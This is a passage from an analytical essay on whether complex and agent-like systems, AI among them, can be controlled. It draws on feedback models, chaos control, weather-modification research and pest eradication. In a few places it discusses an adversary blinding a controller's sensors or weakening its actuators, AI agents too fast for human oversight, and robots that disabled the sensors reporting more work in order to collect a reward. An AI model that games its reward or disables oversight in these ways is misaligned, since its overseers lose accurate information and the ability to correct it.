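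*The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* points out that an opponent of this sort needs only mechanical adjustment, not conscious thought. Wiener's example was a draughts (checkers) program written by Arthur Samuel of IBM. In *God and Golem, Inc*, Wiener explains that such a program scores every legal move by adding up weighted considerations, then makes the move with the highest score. It learns by going back over past games and changing the weights to favour whatever tended to win.

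Suppose that the weights for commanding the board, keeping mobility and keeping pieces are 9, 4 and 4. A move that rates 3, 5 and 2 on these considerations scores 55, and one that rates 5, 1 and 1 scores 53, so the program chooses the first. If its record leads it to change the weights to 10, 3 and 2, the scores become 49 and 55, and it chooses the second. An opponent who had learned to exploit the old weights could no longer do so. Safeguards against a learning system can likewise stop working as the system learns.

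After a day or so of practice, Samuel's draughts program beat him fairly consistently for a long time. Wiener infers that Samuel had not foreseen all the program's new habits, because otherwise he would have beaten it easily. But Samuel was no expert at draughts, and he was winning again after a little more instruction and practice, so the person controlling a machine can learn too. Samuel never lost control of the program in any important sense, because it made only legal moves and he could have switched the machine off.

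Wiener was more worried about machines that pursue a badly chosen goal. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he warns that if the rules of a war game don't match what a country wants, a machine that learns from the game may win on points while sacrificing the country's survival. So a system may count as having its "own" goals, even if it didn't invent them, when it keeps pursuing something its controller doesn't want. The enchanted broom in Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" does this. The apprentice orders it to fetch water and can't make it stop, and when he chops it in half, both halves fetch water.

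### The same shocks from chance and from an opponent

The feedback model makes the difference between Wiener's devils more exact. At each step, the state is multiplied by 1.2, the controller corrects it by at most 2, and a shock moves it by at most 1.

If the shocks are random and average zero, the strongest correction from a positive state *x* makes the average next state 1.2*x* − 2. This is smaller than *x* when *x* is below 10, so below that point the state drifts back towards the target on average. An opponent who wanted to push the state away would choose a shock of +1 every time. This is the worst case described earlier, in which the controller is guaranteed to bring the state back only from below 5. For the random case, the table assumes that every shock between −1 and 1 is equally likely.

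| Starting state | Chance of recovery from random shocks | Chance of recovery against an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Certain | Certain |
| 8 | About 99% | None |
| 12 | About 1% | None |
| Above 15 | None | None |

The controller can guarantee the same band against chance as against an opponent, because a guarantee has to allow for the worst possible luck. Between 5 and 10, good luck would usually let the controller recover, but an opponent removes that luck. Agency therefore shrinks the range from which the controller can expect to recover, but it doesn't eliminate control, because even the cleverest opponent can't win below 5.

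The opponent's shocks are also much easier to predict than random ones, since from a state of 8 they are always +1. They are still harder to control, because the controller's strongest correction is too weak even when the shock is known in advance. This shows that predictability can be a poor guide to controllability, but it doesn't refute step four, which is about what people can't foresee.

An opponent becomes much more dangerous if it can increase its own power. With shocks of up to 1.5, the safe range shrinks from 5 to 2.5. With shocks above about 1.67, the opponent can drive the state away even when it starts at zero. These shocks are still weaker than the controller's corrections, but the state's growth of 20% a step makes up the difference. Random shocks of that size would almost never push the state out of reach.

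The opponent can also attack the control loop. If it makes the sensor read zero, the controller applies no corrections, and shocks of +1 take the state from 0 to beyond 5 in four steps and beyond 15 in eight. By then, no correction can bring it back. If the opponent weakens the actuator so that corrections can't exceed 1, the controller can't guarantee any band. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* mentions robots that learned to collect a reward for finishing a job by disabling the sensors that would have detected more work. The people relying on those sensors lost their information even though the robots weren't hostile to anyone.

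In some contests, prediction matters more than it does in the model. Suppose a guard can watch only one of two doors each night. A thief who picks a door at random fails half the time whatever the guard does, but a thief who learns the guard's routine always gets in. If the guard instead chooses a door by coin toss each night, any thief will fail half the time. This works without predicting the thief, as long as the thief can't predict the guard. Dennett similarly argues that people need some privacy of thought to protect themselves from manipulation, but that many have inflated this need into a desire for absolute unpredictability.

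### Autonomy and oversight

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, which studies the effects of powerful technologies, applies the claim about goals to AI. In *AI: Autonomous or controllable? Pick one* (2025), an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, he describes autonomy as the ability to keep acting without human input or oversight. Since control requires that input or oversight, he calls autonomy and control "almost antithetical". He also distinguishes a system that is under control from one that is safe. Parents try hard to keep their children safe, but the children don't control them. Employees may disagree with their chief executive about nearly everything and still do as they are told.

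Autonomy and control conflict less than his definition suggests. People can have control without constantly using it, as the delivery company does when it lets its drivers drive. Chai and Railton note that a driverless car must avoid accidents without waiting for a human decision, even though its passenger chooses the destination. So autonomy rules out exact steering but still allows bounding and withdrawal.

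Autonomy makes it harder to know when to intervene. The interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, imagines telling an AI system to make money, going to sleep, and waking to find that it has done 20,000 things. At ten seconds each, he would need more than 55 hours to check them all. He could check a random 200 in about half an hour. If 1% of the actions were harmful, he would have an 87% chance of finding at least one. But if only one action was disastrous, he would have a 99% chance of missing it. He could learn from a sample whether the system generally behaves badly, but to prevent rare disasters he would need limits set in advance, such as a spending cap.

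Aguirre's main argument that superintelligence would be uncontrollable is about speed. He asks whether anybody could control a person who worked a thousand times faster than everyone else. Even a person who wanted to be a good employee would tire of waiting hours or days for each answer and start making decisions alone. Such a worker could do about 333 days' work while a supervisor slept for eight hours. In the feedback model, this is a long delay between measurement and correction, and a delay of only five steps was too long for a controller with corrections of at most 2.

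But a delay is a problem whether or not the system has goals. In the Flash Crash, trading programs acted faster than people could respond, though they weren't trying to escape anyone's control, and an automatic pause was fast enough to stop them. Agency makes the problem worse because an agent may resist being slowed down. Aguirre points out that a system that has to keep returning for human feedback runs at human speed, so speed is partly a design choice. But companies want AI agents largely because they work without waiting for people, so slowing them down makes them less useful. Chai and Railton illustrate the appeal of this independence with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers argued that it played better as they removed human input.

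In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023) objects to combining high capability, generality and autonomy in one system. He describes current AI systems as highly capable but narrow, general but in need of constant oversight, or autonomous but limited in scope, whereas full AGI would have all three properties. He would rather have developers choose the properties that each job requires. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins needs great ability but little autonomy, and a driverless car needs autonomy but doesn't need to know about virology. He thinks controlling superintelligence would be hopeless, like "a fern controlling General Motors", and that people would have to rely on its sharing their aims. But a fern has no goals, sensors or means of acting on a company, so it cannot be a controller at all, whereas even a slow and outmatched government can.

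### Whether machines want anything

All this assumes that it makes sense to attribute goals to a machine. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow rejects that assumption in *Computers Don't Want* (2025), his reply to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people can reason about advanced AI as though it had desires. Fortnow argues that a computer only follows simple instructions. He accepts that these can produce immensely complex behaviour, and that Rice's theorem limits what anyone can learn about a program's output from its code. But he doesn't consider complexity, or people's failure to understand an algorithm, evidence that it has desires. He attributes any appearance of goals to training and worries more about how people will use the technology.

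Complexity isn't evidence of agency. The weather is far more complex than a robot vacuum cleaner but has less agency. Not every surprising output is a sign of a hidden will, and being unable to predict a system's effects across contexts doesn't show that the system will resist control.

Although a system's complexity is not evidence of agency, there may be other evidence. Several of Fortnow's readers objected that brains may also follow simple rules at a low level, and that the same system can be described in terms of both instructions and goals. The psychologist William James proposed a behavioural test in 1890. Iron filings drawn towards a magnet just press against a card placed in between, but Romeo will find a way round a wall to reach Juliet. By this test, a good chess program has goals within the game, because it finds another way to win when its opponent blocks the first, and the opponent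 faces the same moves whether or not the program wants to win in any deeper sense.

The Internet Governance Project takes a position close to Fortnow's. It argues in an essay that only living things can have values, that people give machines their objectives, and that the machines have an off switch. But one of the essay's examples of first-order control is a guided missile that homes in on a target its user chose. The missile's goal comes entirely from a person, yet the missile still corrects for the target's attempts to dodge, which an ordinary shell can't do. If the missile has no link to its user, the user can't call it off.

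The essay also discusses drones that attacked soldiers in Libya in 2020. A United Nations report described them as programmed to attack without needing a data connection to their operator. The essay concludes that autonomous weapons eliminate neither human control nor human responsibility. It is persuasive about responsibility, since people programmed and launched the weapons. But people can be responsible for a weapon they can no longer control, such as a fired shell or a drone with no data connection. Looking for the humans behind the machine, as the essay advises, identifies whom to blame and often who could have prevented the harm, but it doesn't show that anyone could stop the weapon after launch.

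### Goals that nobody intended

Forrest Landry, the systems theorist who expects machines' physical needs to make the planet unlivable for people, doesn't think danger depends on agency either. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Forrest Landry Part 1*, he says that an advanced planning system doesn't have to be an agent, because it may just help people make better plans. His argument about physical needs relies on natural selection instead of an agent's intentions. Wiener had already noted that selection creates an appearance of purpose, because patterns that happen to be stable last and the rest disappear.

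A smaller example shows how this can make a system hard to control. Suppose a newspaper's software tests several headlines for each article, keeps the one that attracts the most clicks, and produces new headlines by varying the winners. If exaggeration attracts clicks, the headlines will become more and more exaggerated, though nobody intends it. If the editor bans the word "shocking", the software will end up selecting exaggerated headlines that avoid the word.

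In the feedback model, selection is harder to control than chance but easier than an opponent. If selection makes harmful shocks more common, so that shocks average +0.5 instead of zero, the average drift points back towards the target only below 7.5, compared with 10 for random shocks and 5 for an opponent. An agent that expects an inspection next week can also plan ahead and behave well until the inspector leaves, whereas selection favours only what has already worked. So Landry is right that goal-like effects don't require intention, but selection alone is usually easier to control than an agent that plans. If "agency" includes selection, the claim about goals covers Landry's case, but it then becomes a claim about persistent pressure in one direction rather than about goals in the ordinary sense.

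Crook argues in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* that recommender systems, which choose what people see on video and social media sites, are neither ordinary tools nor full agents. They score well on pursuing a goal, learning and adapting to each user, but poorly on autonomy, having a body and reflecting on their aims. People recognise agents mainly by outward signs such as a body and self-propelled movement, so they don't notice that these systems are agent-like and don't guard against them.

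Crook defines system A as adversarial to system B if A behaves as if it were maximising a measure that depends on B's acting against B's own higher-order goals. These are the goals a person chooses on reflection, such as health or a career. The definition depends only on behaviour, so the system doesn't need to know what the user's goals are. Crook then sets four conditions for saying that this mixture of properties helps explain a harm:

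1. The user suffers harm from acting against their own higher-order goals.
2. The system behaves adversarially.
3. The harm would have been less without the system's agent-like properties.
4. The harm would have been less if the user had recognised the system as an agent.

For digital addiction, Crook has reasonable evidence for the first and third conditions. Many users say they spend more time on these sites than they want, and one study found that recommender systems contributed significantly to excessive use of video sites. The fourth condition has the weakest support, as he admits. Studies have found that people react differently to a system depending on how researchers describe it, but this evidence is only suggestive.

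The second condition is true only part of the time. If someone wants to watch videos for an hour, a system that maximises viewing time serves that goal for the first hour and works against it afterwards. Calling the system an adversary is still useful because it explains why the user's defences tend to fail. When a person gets bored with cookery videos and is about to stop, the system shows them something else. The company can change what the system maximises or switch it off. A single system can therefore be under one party's control while resisting another's, so anyone who claims that it is uncontrollable has to specify who is trying to control it.

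### Trains, employees and companies

Plenty of harm occurs without any agent resisting control. The Internet Governance Project compares a drone that kills the wrong people to a high-speed train that runs out of control. A train with failed brakes crashes because it lacks a working actuator. It has no goals, and complexity has little to do with the crash. At Three Mile Island, a misleading sensor kept the operators from recognizing that a valve was stuck.

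Langdon Winner described a slower loss of control with no opponent, which *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* illustrates with military computing. Commanders adopt computer networks to make their forces more flexible, but generals then can't resist giving orders to corporals by video link. Fighting speeds up until people can't follow it, so analysts recommend giving machines more decisions. The essay adds that "No proto-Skynet need exist", meaning that no hostile computer network like the one in the *Terminator* films has to be manipulating the army, even if an observer might suspect it. Each decision makes sense to the people who make it, but together the decisions create a dependence that nobody chose. If agency were the only obstacle to control, this dependence would be easy to reverse, and it doesn't seem to be.

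People also control many agents fairly well. An employer can't predict everything its staff will do, and some would prefer to do other things, but it can control them through wages, supervision, limited authority and the threat of dismissal. Companies are more capable than any of their employees and often have goals that conflict with the public's, but governments can inspect them, fine them and close them down. These controls mostly limit what agents do or remove them, rather than steer them exactly.

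Companies sometimes resist regulation in the two ways that are most dangerous according to the model. They enlarge their powers by lobbying for weaker rules, and they occasionally corrupt a regulator's sensors. Volkswagen programmed millions of diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and pollute less during them. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The deception lasted for years, which shows how much damage an agent can do to a feedback loop. It ended after researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust on ordinary roads. Their measurements served as a second sensor, and the cars' software did not detect that it was being tested. American authorities made the deception public in 2015, and Volkswagen later paid more than $30 billion in fines, compensation and other costs.

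These examples may be too reassuring as a guide to very capable AI. Regulators and companies both consist of people, who think at the same speed, and every company depends on courts, banks and staff. *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, an essay on the EA Forum, draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that the answer to its title question is less alarming than most experts assume, because agents powerful enough to hurt one another often cooperate or keep out of each other's way. On this view, people would be safe without controlling the AI, but only if they kept enough power to matter, which Aguirre doubts.

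Agency therefore adds to complexity as an explanation rather than replacing it. Comparing noughts and crosses with chess shows how the two interact. Wiener notes that the best policy for noughts and crosses is fully known, so a player who follows it will never lose, even to a superintelligence. Nobody has worked out a complete policy for chess, and a strong program can beat any human. The opponent may be equally determined to win both games, but chess gives it far more room to make moves a human can't counter. So people can control an agent by restricting what it is able to do, as a bank does when it lets a new clerk approve small loans but not large ones.

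## What weather, released species and pests show

The weather is hard to predict and control even though, unlike employees and companies, it has no goals that could lead it to resist. People have tried for decades to control the weather and various pests, with very mixed results. If step four were true, every successful attempt would have depended on foresight.

### Holding a chaotic system in place

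Chaos is rule-governed behaviour in which tiny differences at the start grow until long-range prediction fails. A single line of arithmetic can produce it. The logistic map, a simple model of a breeding population, is the rule

next *x* = *rx*(1 − *x*),

where *x* is the size of the population as a share of a fixed maximum, and *r* measures how fast it breeds. At *r* = 3.9, *x* jumps around between about 0.10 and 0.98 and never settles down. If *x* were exactly 1 − 1/*r*, or about 0.744, it would stay there forever, but this fixed point is unstable. A small deviation from it changes sign and becomes 1.9 times as large at each step, so an error of one millionth reaches about 0.1 in eighteen steps. To forecast eighteen steps further ahead, someone would need a measurement about 100,000 times as accurate.

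In *Controlling Chaos*, Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990) showed how to control a chaotic system with small corrections. Such a system typically contains infinitely many unstable repeating states and sooner or later passes close to each. The operator picks one, waits for the system to come near it, and then makes a small correction at every step to keep the system there.

For the logistic map, the correction is a temporary change in *r*. Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues (2000), in *The control of chaos*, work through the same map at *r* = 3.8. Their formula for the correction is

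change in *r* = *r*(2*x*\* − 1)(*x* − *x*\*) / [*x*\*(1 − *x*\*)],

where *x*\* is the value to hold. At *r* = 3.9, if *x* is 0.01 above the fixed point, the formula says to raise *r* by about 0.1 for one step. Without the correction, the next *x* would be about 0.724, almost twice as far from the fixed point on the other side. With it, the next *x* is about 0.743, and less than a tenth of the deviation remains. The next correction is then only about 0.009, in the opposite direction.

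If the operator can't change *r* by more than 0.1, the method works only when *x* is within about 0.01 of the fixed point. If *x* were spread evenly across its range, it would come that close about once in 44 steps. Halving the limit on changes to *r* doubles the average wait.

The operator doesn't need to know the equation. Ott and colleagues explain how to estimate everything the method requires from a record of the system's past behaviour. Random noise sometimes knocks the system away from the chosen state, and the operator then has to wait for it to return. In Ott and colleagues' noisy simulations of 1,500 steps, the system stayed near the chosen state except for occasional bursts away from it, which were rarer when the noise was weaker. According to Boccaletti and colleagues, experimenters have since controlled chaos in lasers, chemical reactions and a rabbit's heart.

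When a system is sensitive to small causes, long forecasts fail because errors too small to notice eventually grow large. But a deliberate push grows in the same way. Near the fixed point, moving *x* by one millionth changes its value eighteen steps later by about 0.1, so an operator who can choose the push has a lot of influence with very little effort. In a stable system, small pushes fade. At *r* = 2.5, the same map settles at 0.6, and even a permanent increase of 0.1 in *r* moves it only to about 0.615.

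So step four is false if "foresee" means making a long-range forecast. Nobody with ordinary measurements can say where an uncontrolled *x* will be in fifty steps, but an operator can hold it near 0.744 indefinitely. The operator still needs a short-range prediction of how a change in *r* will affect the next *x*. Small pushes can hold the system only in states it could already repeat, so they can't hold *x* at 0.5, for example. The operator also can't choose when control begins.

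### Steering simulated weather

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz found chaos in a model of moving air in the early 1960s. The model has only three variables, and its state traces a butterfly shape, looping around one wing and crossing to the other at irregular intervals. Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, tried to keep the state in one wing.

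One simulation stood in for nature. The controller received only a noisy measurement of its state every eight steps; a loop takes about 75. After each measurement, it ran three forecasts from slightly different estimates of the current state. If any of them crossed to the other wing, the controller pushed nature slightly at each of the seven steps before the next measurement. It calculated these pushes from the difference between a forecast that crossed and one that didn't, since random pushes were ineffective.

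Miyoshi and Sun ran 40 simulations of 8,000 steps for each combination of settings and counted a run as a success only if nature stayed in one wing throughout. The table gives the results for forecasts four loops long.

| Size of each push | Successful runs out of 40 |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 39 |
| 0.5 | 21 |

The best of these pushes was less than a sixth the size of the average error in the controller's estimate of the state, which was 0.32, and larger pushes gave worse results. The controller could therefore steer nature with pushes much smaller than its uncertainty about nature's state.

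This experiment gives step four more support than the logistic map does. Control rarely worked with forecasts shorter than about two and a half loops, so the controller had to predict a crossing well in advance. But errors in this model grow about two and a half times every 100 steps, so a forecast from such noisy measurements is worthless after several loops, and 8,000 steps is more than 100 loops. By making a new forecast every eight steps, the controller kept nature in one wing for far longer than anyone could have predicted its path.

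In *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023) later used small pushes to avoid extreme events in a larger, more realistic model that the controller could only partly observe. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) introduced another way to calculate the pushes and tested it on the butterfly model.

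In *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) then applied that method to a simulated cyclone in an area 2,000 kilometres square. Every hour for 72 hours, the controller made a one-hour forecast and removed some water vapour from the air near the sea. Removing it about 250 kilometres from the storm's centre was most effective. The cyclone weakened in five of the six versions of the experiment, all but the one that restricted the interventions most. Sawada and colleagues say that their goal was to find useful interventions, and that they have not shown real cyclones to be controllable.

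*Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) tests interventions on machine-learning weather models because conventional models need too much computing power for many rapid experiments. Forecasters use measurements to correct a simulated atmosphere, a procedure called data assimilation. Miyoshi (2026) argues that weather control is the mathematical mirror image of this procedure, in which people would push the real atmosphere towards a simulated one that they prefer. His research institute in Japan, RIKEN iTHEMS, describes this in *A New Principle for Controlling the "Butterfly Effect"* (2026) as a theoretical path to control beyond the usual limits of predictability.

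Sawada (2026), in *Regional Chaos Synchronization towards controlling high-dimensional open environmental systems*, draws a less hopeful conclusion from the same idea. Data assimilation makes large changes across the whole simulated atmosphere, which nobody could do to the real one. People could act only within a small region, and differences from the desired weather would keep flowing in from outside. Sawada estimates that control would last for a time of about

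(1/λ) ln[(γ + λ)*E*in / (*bE*out)],

where λ is the rate at which the differences outside grow, γ is the rate at which the controller reduces those inside, and *b* measures how strongly the outside affects the inside. *E*in and *E*out are the differences inside and outside at the start.

Because of the logarithm, extra strength helps very little. If the differences outside the region doubled every two days, making γ + λ ten times as large would extend control by less than a week. It helps more to choose a target that differs from the natural weather only inside the region, such as a weaker version of one isolated storm.

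Sawada also simulated a chaotic system from 100 pairs of starting points. The system followed the chosen path when enough controls were spread over the whole area. With controls of the same strength and spacing in only one small region, it followed the path briefly and then drifted away. The system was equally chaotic in both cases, so the difference came from how much of it the controller could reach. But the limited reach was so damaging because errors grew. This is probably the best support from nature for step four.

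### What control of real weather lacks

American researchers first tried to weaken a hurricane by seeding its clouds in October 1947, as part of Project Cirrus. In September 1961, an aircraft dropped eight canisters of silver iodide into Hurricane Esther, and another aircraft then recorded weaker winds near the eye. The American government's Project Stormfury followed in 1962 and ran until the early 1980s. It seeded only a few hurricanes, the last in 1971, and never confirmed a reliable effect, partly because hurricanes change a lot on their own. People trying to control a system need to distinguish their own effects from natural variation to learn which corrections work.

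A Japanese trial shows how hard measurement still is. *A Real-Time Remote-Sensing-Guided Decision-Support Framework for Cloud-Seeding Operations* (Kotsuki, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign over Toyama Bay in January 2026. A satellite photographed the clouds every two and a half minutes, but the pictures reached the team five to ten minutes late. The cloud the team chose on 13 January lasted about 20 minutes. The aircraft had no internet connection, so the ground team gave directions by voice, and the crew released dry ice just before the cloud began to break up naturally. In the cyclone simulation, by contrast, the controller received hourly measurements of wind, temperature and humidity about every ten kilometres, with very small errors.

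The simulated controller also had a better model than any real forecaster has. Sawada and colleagues used the same program to simulate nature and to make the forecasts, so the forecasts could contain errors about the state of the storm but not about the laws governing it, whereas real forecasts contain both kinds of error.

Even small changes to the atmosphere are large by human standards. The interventions that worked in the cyclone simulation removed about half a gram of water from each kilogram of air in the lowest 500 metres. Over 1,000 square kilometres, a possible upper limit for each intervention according to the study, that is roughly 300,000 tonnes of water. The Toyama team released only 30 kilograms of dry ice. They chose a small amount partly for safety, after simulations indicated that it was unlikely to affect the snowfall much, and they don't claim to have changed the weather.

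Even so, they held two public briefings, consulted local governments and the air force, passed a safety review and published their criteria for cancelling a flight. Changing a dangerous storm would raise much harder questions of authority. Moving heavy rain away from a city might send it to a farming district, whose residents would want to know who had decided this. It would be hard to prove whether the district would have flooded anyway. Miyoshi and Sun caution that one wing of the butterfly may not be desirable in every respect, and that real operations would need social, ethical and legal agreement.

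Nobody now controls the weather. Whether it is uncontrollable depends on *T*, the set of states that people want. No controller that anyone can now describe seems able to make the whole atmosphere follow a chosen path. But a Japanese research programme aims to find ways of making heavy rain less intense by 2050. That is a far more modest *T*, and the mathematics of chaos does not rule it out.

### One moth on two continents

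Unlike the weather, which nobody can copy, living things copy themselves. The moth *Cactoblastis cactorum*, whose caterpillars eat prickly pear cactuses from the inside, is probably the closest natural parallel to a copied artefact, because each moth is much like the next and nobody can recall them after release.

Settlers had brought prickly pear to Australia, and by the mid-1920s it covered about 24 million hectares, roughly the area of the United Kingdom. Scientists checked that the caterpillars of a cactus-eating moth wouldn't eat crops, and in 1925 they imported fewer than 3,000 of the moth's eggs from Argentina. They bred the moths and began releasing them in 1926. By about 1933 the caterpillars had destroyed most of the dense cactus.

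The Americas, unlike Australia, have many native cactuses. In 1957 officials released the moth on the Caribbean island of Nevis to control prickly pear on grazing land. It spread across the region, partly because people took it to other islands, and reached the Florida Keys by 1989, possibly in imported garden plants. It then moved along the Gulf coast towards Texas. In Florida it attacks rare native cactuses, and it threatens Mexico, which has dozens of native prickly pear species and grows the plant for food.

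This history fits the first three steps of the argument quite well, because nearly identical organisms had very different effects in different places, and the people who released them in Australia didn't foresee what would happen in Florida. But the moth behaved the same way on both continents. The early tests had shown that it ate prickly pear, so anyone could have predicted that it would harm native species if it reached them. The uncertainty was about whether and when it would arrive.

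Predicting the moth's arrival would not have been enough to stop it, because nobody could withdraw the moths once they were released. The officials on Nevis had the most control just before they opened the cages. The case is a strong argument for caution about irreversible releases, even of organisms whose behaviour is well understood.

An irreversible release can sometimes still be controlled, however. In 2006 the moth appeared on Isla Mujeres, off Mexico's Caribbean coast, and it soon reached a neighbouring island. Workers destroyed infested plants, set traps and released sterile moths, and Mexico declared both islands free of the moth in 2009. They succeeded because they found it early, while it was confined to small islands. The populations in Florida were too large and widespread for the same approach.

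### The screwworm and the barrier in Panama

The campaign against the New World screwworm shows that people can control a pest without predicting each outbreak. The screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat the living flesh of cattle, other mammals and occasionally people. Factories breed enormous numbers of the flies and sterilise them with radiation, and aircraft release them. A female usually mates only once, so if she mates with a sterile male, none of her eggs hatch.

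Suppose an area has a million wild males and as many females, and the population would normally grow fivefold each generation. If officials release nine million sterile males per generation, and females don't distinguish between the two kinds, only one female in ten mates with a fertile male. The next generation is 5 × 1/10, or half, as large as the last. The same release now gives 18 sterile males for every wild one, so the population falls faster. The number of wild males falls from 1,000,000 to 500,000, then to about 132,000, 9,500, 50 and zero.

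The sterile males find the females by themselves, so officials don't need to predict which cow will be infested next. They do need to know how the fly mates and roughly how many there are, and they have to release enough sterile males over the whole area. In the example, nine million sterile males per generation are enough only if there are fewer than 2.25 million wild males. With three million wild males, the population would grow by a quarter in the next generation and faster after that. As in the feedback model, a correction of limited size works only below a threshold.

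The United States eradicated the screwworm in 1966, according to KEDT's *Screwworm cases surpass 190 in U.S. as November infestations surge* (2026). Flies from Mexico soon caused new outbreaks, including one with more than 90,000 cases in 1972, so the campaign moved south through Mexico and Central America. It eventually reached eastern Panama, where regular releases of sterile flies maintained a barrier across a narrow strip of land. The fly appeared in the Florida Keys in 2016. Officials released sterile flies there and had ended the outbreak by 2017, according to The Fence Post's *HHS and USDA confirm singular traveler-associated new world screwworm case* (2025).

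The barrier failed in 2023, when cases surged in Panama. The fly then spread north through Central America to Mexico. FOX 7 Austin's *U.S. New World Screwworm cases rise to 20 as Texas outbreak expands* (2026) reported in June 2026 that Mexico had recorded more than 29,000 cases since November 2024. The first American case of the current outbreak was a three-week-old calf in Zavala County, Texas, on 3 June 2026. KEDT's *New World screwworm cases surge to 79* (2026) reports a lull in August and September, but cases then rose again. By 29 November officials had confirmed 191 infestations in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, including 36 in October and 104 in November, and 97 were still active on that date.

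Officials expected the fly to arrive but still couldn't keep it out. In June 2025 the American government announced a plan to push the fly back to Panama, which included traps along the Mexican border and a new factory for sterile flies. The governor of Texas declared a disaster in January 2026, four months before the first case in the state. Earlier officials had kept the fly out for decades without forecasting each outbreak.

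KEDT reports that the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization lists increased animal movement, illegal livestock trade, environmental pressures and gaps in surveillance and response as contributing factors. Most of these concern how well the barrier was maintained rather than unexpected behaviour by the fly. There was also less capacity to produce sterile flies. A factory in southern Mexico once produced up to about 500 million a week, but it closed in the early 2010s, and the plant in Panama was making only about 100 million a week when the outbreak began. Given the threshold in the example, having fewer sterile flies and more wild ones makes control more likely to fail.

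The earlier success shows that the fly was controllable, and it probably still is if governments pay for enough sterile flies and restrict the movement of livestock. But the method depends on the fly's biology, and would be much less effective against a species whose females mated many times or one that factories couldn't breed in large numbers. The screwworm is therefore a counterexample to the claim that control requires foresight, but it doesn't show that every pest is controllable.

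### How far the analogy with technology goes

Technical systems resemble these natural ones in how their parts interact. Kolt and colleagues note that algorithms that predict house prices can influence the prices that later predictions depend on, and that a power cut can cause an internet outage that leads to further power cuts. Through such loops, small causes can have large effects, as in the atmosphere. Failures are also easier to contain where there are few connections, just as the screwworm was easier to hold at a narrow strip of land than across the plains of Texas. Smuggled cattle can carry the screwworm across such a barrier, and data can similarly cross the boundaries engineers set around software.

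The same mathematics sometimes applies to natural and technical systems. In *Controlling complex networks with complex nodes*, D'Souza, di Bernardo and Liu (2023) review research on power grids, social networks and living systems. Controlling a fairly small fraction of a network's nodes is sometimes enough to steer its collective behaviour. They add that it may be enough to keep a system within bounds, for example away from collapse. But they caution that methods for networks whose connections change over time still need work. The connections between copies of a program and their users change constantly, so this limitation applies to them.

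The analogy is weakest on the question of control, because artefacts usually have several means of control that nature lacks. Nobody owned the moths in Florida or could order them to stop. Nobody had a blueprint of the moth to check for unwanted behaviour, or a log of where each one had gone. A software company usually has the source code, may receive reports from the machines that run it, and can often send all of them a correction. The Australian scientists had no comparable way in 1989 to stop the caterpillars from eating cactus. A court or regulator can also hold an artefact's owner responsible, but a hurricane has no owner.

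Other differences make technology harder to control. The screwworm takes about three weeks to produce a new generation, while a program can spread around the world in minutes. One method worked across a continent because the fly mates the same way in Panama and Texas, but people constantly find new uses for software. People also react to forecasts and rules, unlike the weather.

Some artefacts also have no owner who can still reach them. If a company goes bankrupt and its program keeps running on machines that never contact a server, nobody may know how many copies remain or be able to change them. Such a program is more like the moth than like software that its maker updates every week.

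## Whether copying makes a system harder or easier to control

The argument for uncontrollability begins with copying, because each new copy adds a context in which something can go wrong. But how many copies will fail at once depends mostly on whether the failures have a common cause, rather than on the number of contexts.

### Independent and shared failures

Suppose a program has a million copies, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, an average of 10 copies will fail per day. Nobody can predict which ones will fail, but the total will be between 4 and 17 on about 39 days out of 40, so a repair team that can fix 20 copies a day will almost always keep up.

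Suppose instead that copies fail only when a shared trigger disables all of them, and that this trigger also has a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring each day. The average is still 10 failures a day, but the standard deviation is about 3,160. All million copies fail together about once every 274 years, and the same repair team would need 137 years to fix them.

Even a slight correlation makes a big difference. If *n* copies each fail with probability *p*, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the standard deviation of the total is

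√(*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]).

If only a thousandth of each copy's risk comes from the shared trigger, ρ is 0.001 and the standard deviation is about 100, ten times the average. Adding copies makes the total number of failures more predictable relative to its average when failures are independent, but soon stops doing so when they are correlated.

Variety of contexts, the source of the trouble according to step three, can protect against widespread failure. A flaw in how a program handles Swedish postcodes won't stop the copies in Brazil. Defenders of the argument can fairly answer that the contexts also interact, according to step two, and that interaction can turn one failure into many, as in Perrow's normal accidents. But then they need to show that the failures are correlated.

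Identical copies are also easier to repair. When a million copies share a flaw, engineers have to diagnose it only once, and a fix that works on one copy will usually work on the rest if the engineers can deliver it.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy the whole harvest if every field contains the same crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can do harm even without a disaster of this kind.

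In their model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order, and each firm takes the highest remaining candidate on its list. A firm can make its own list or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only one of three candidates is good. Each firm's recruiter ranks that candidate first 50% of the time, second 20% and last 30%, and the two recruiters' mistakes are independent. The algorithm ranks that candidate first 60% of the time, second 15% and last 25%.

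If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two names on a single list and miss the good candidate 25% of the time. They would miss the good candidate only 20% of the time if both used their own recruiters, because the second recruiter may correct the first one's mistake. Yet each firm is more likely to get the good candidate by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly mild conditions, firms can do worse overall when each makes the best choice for itself.

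This loss is predictable, since anyone who knows the percentages can calculate it. It is uncontrolled because neither firm has a reason to change, but an agreement between them could prevent it.

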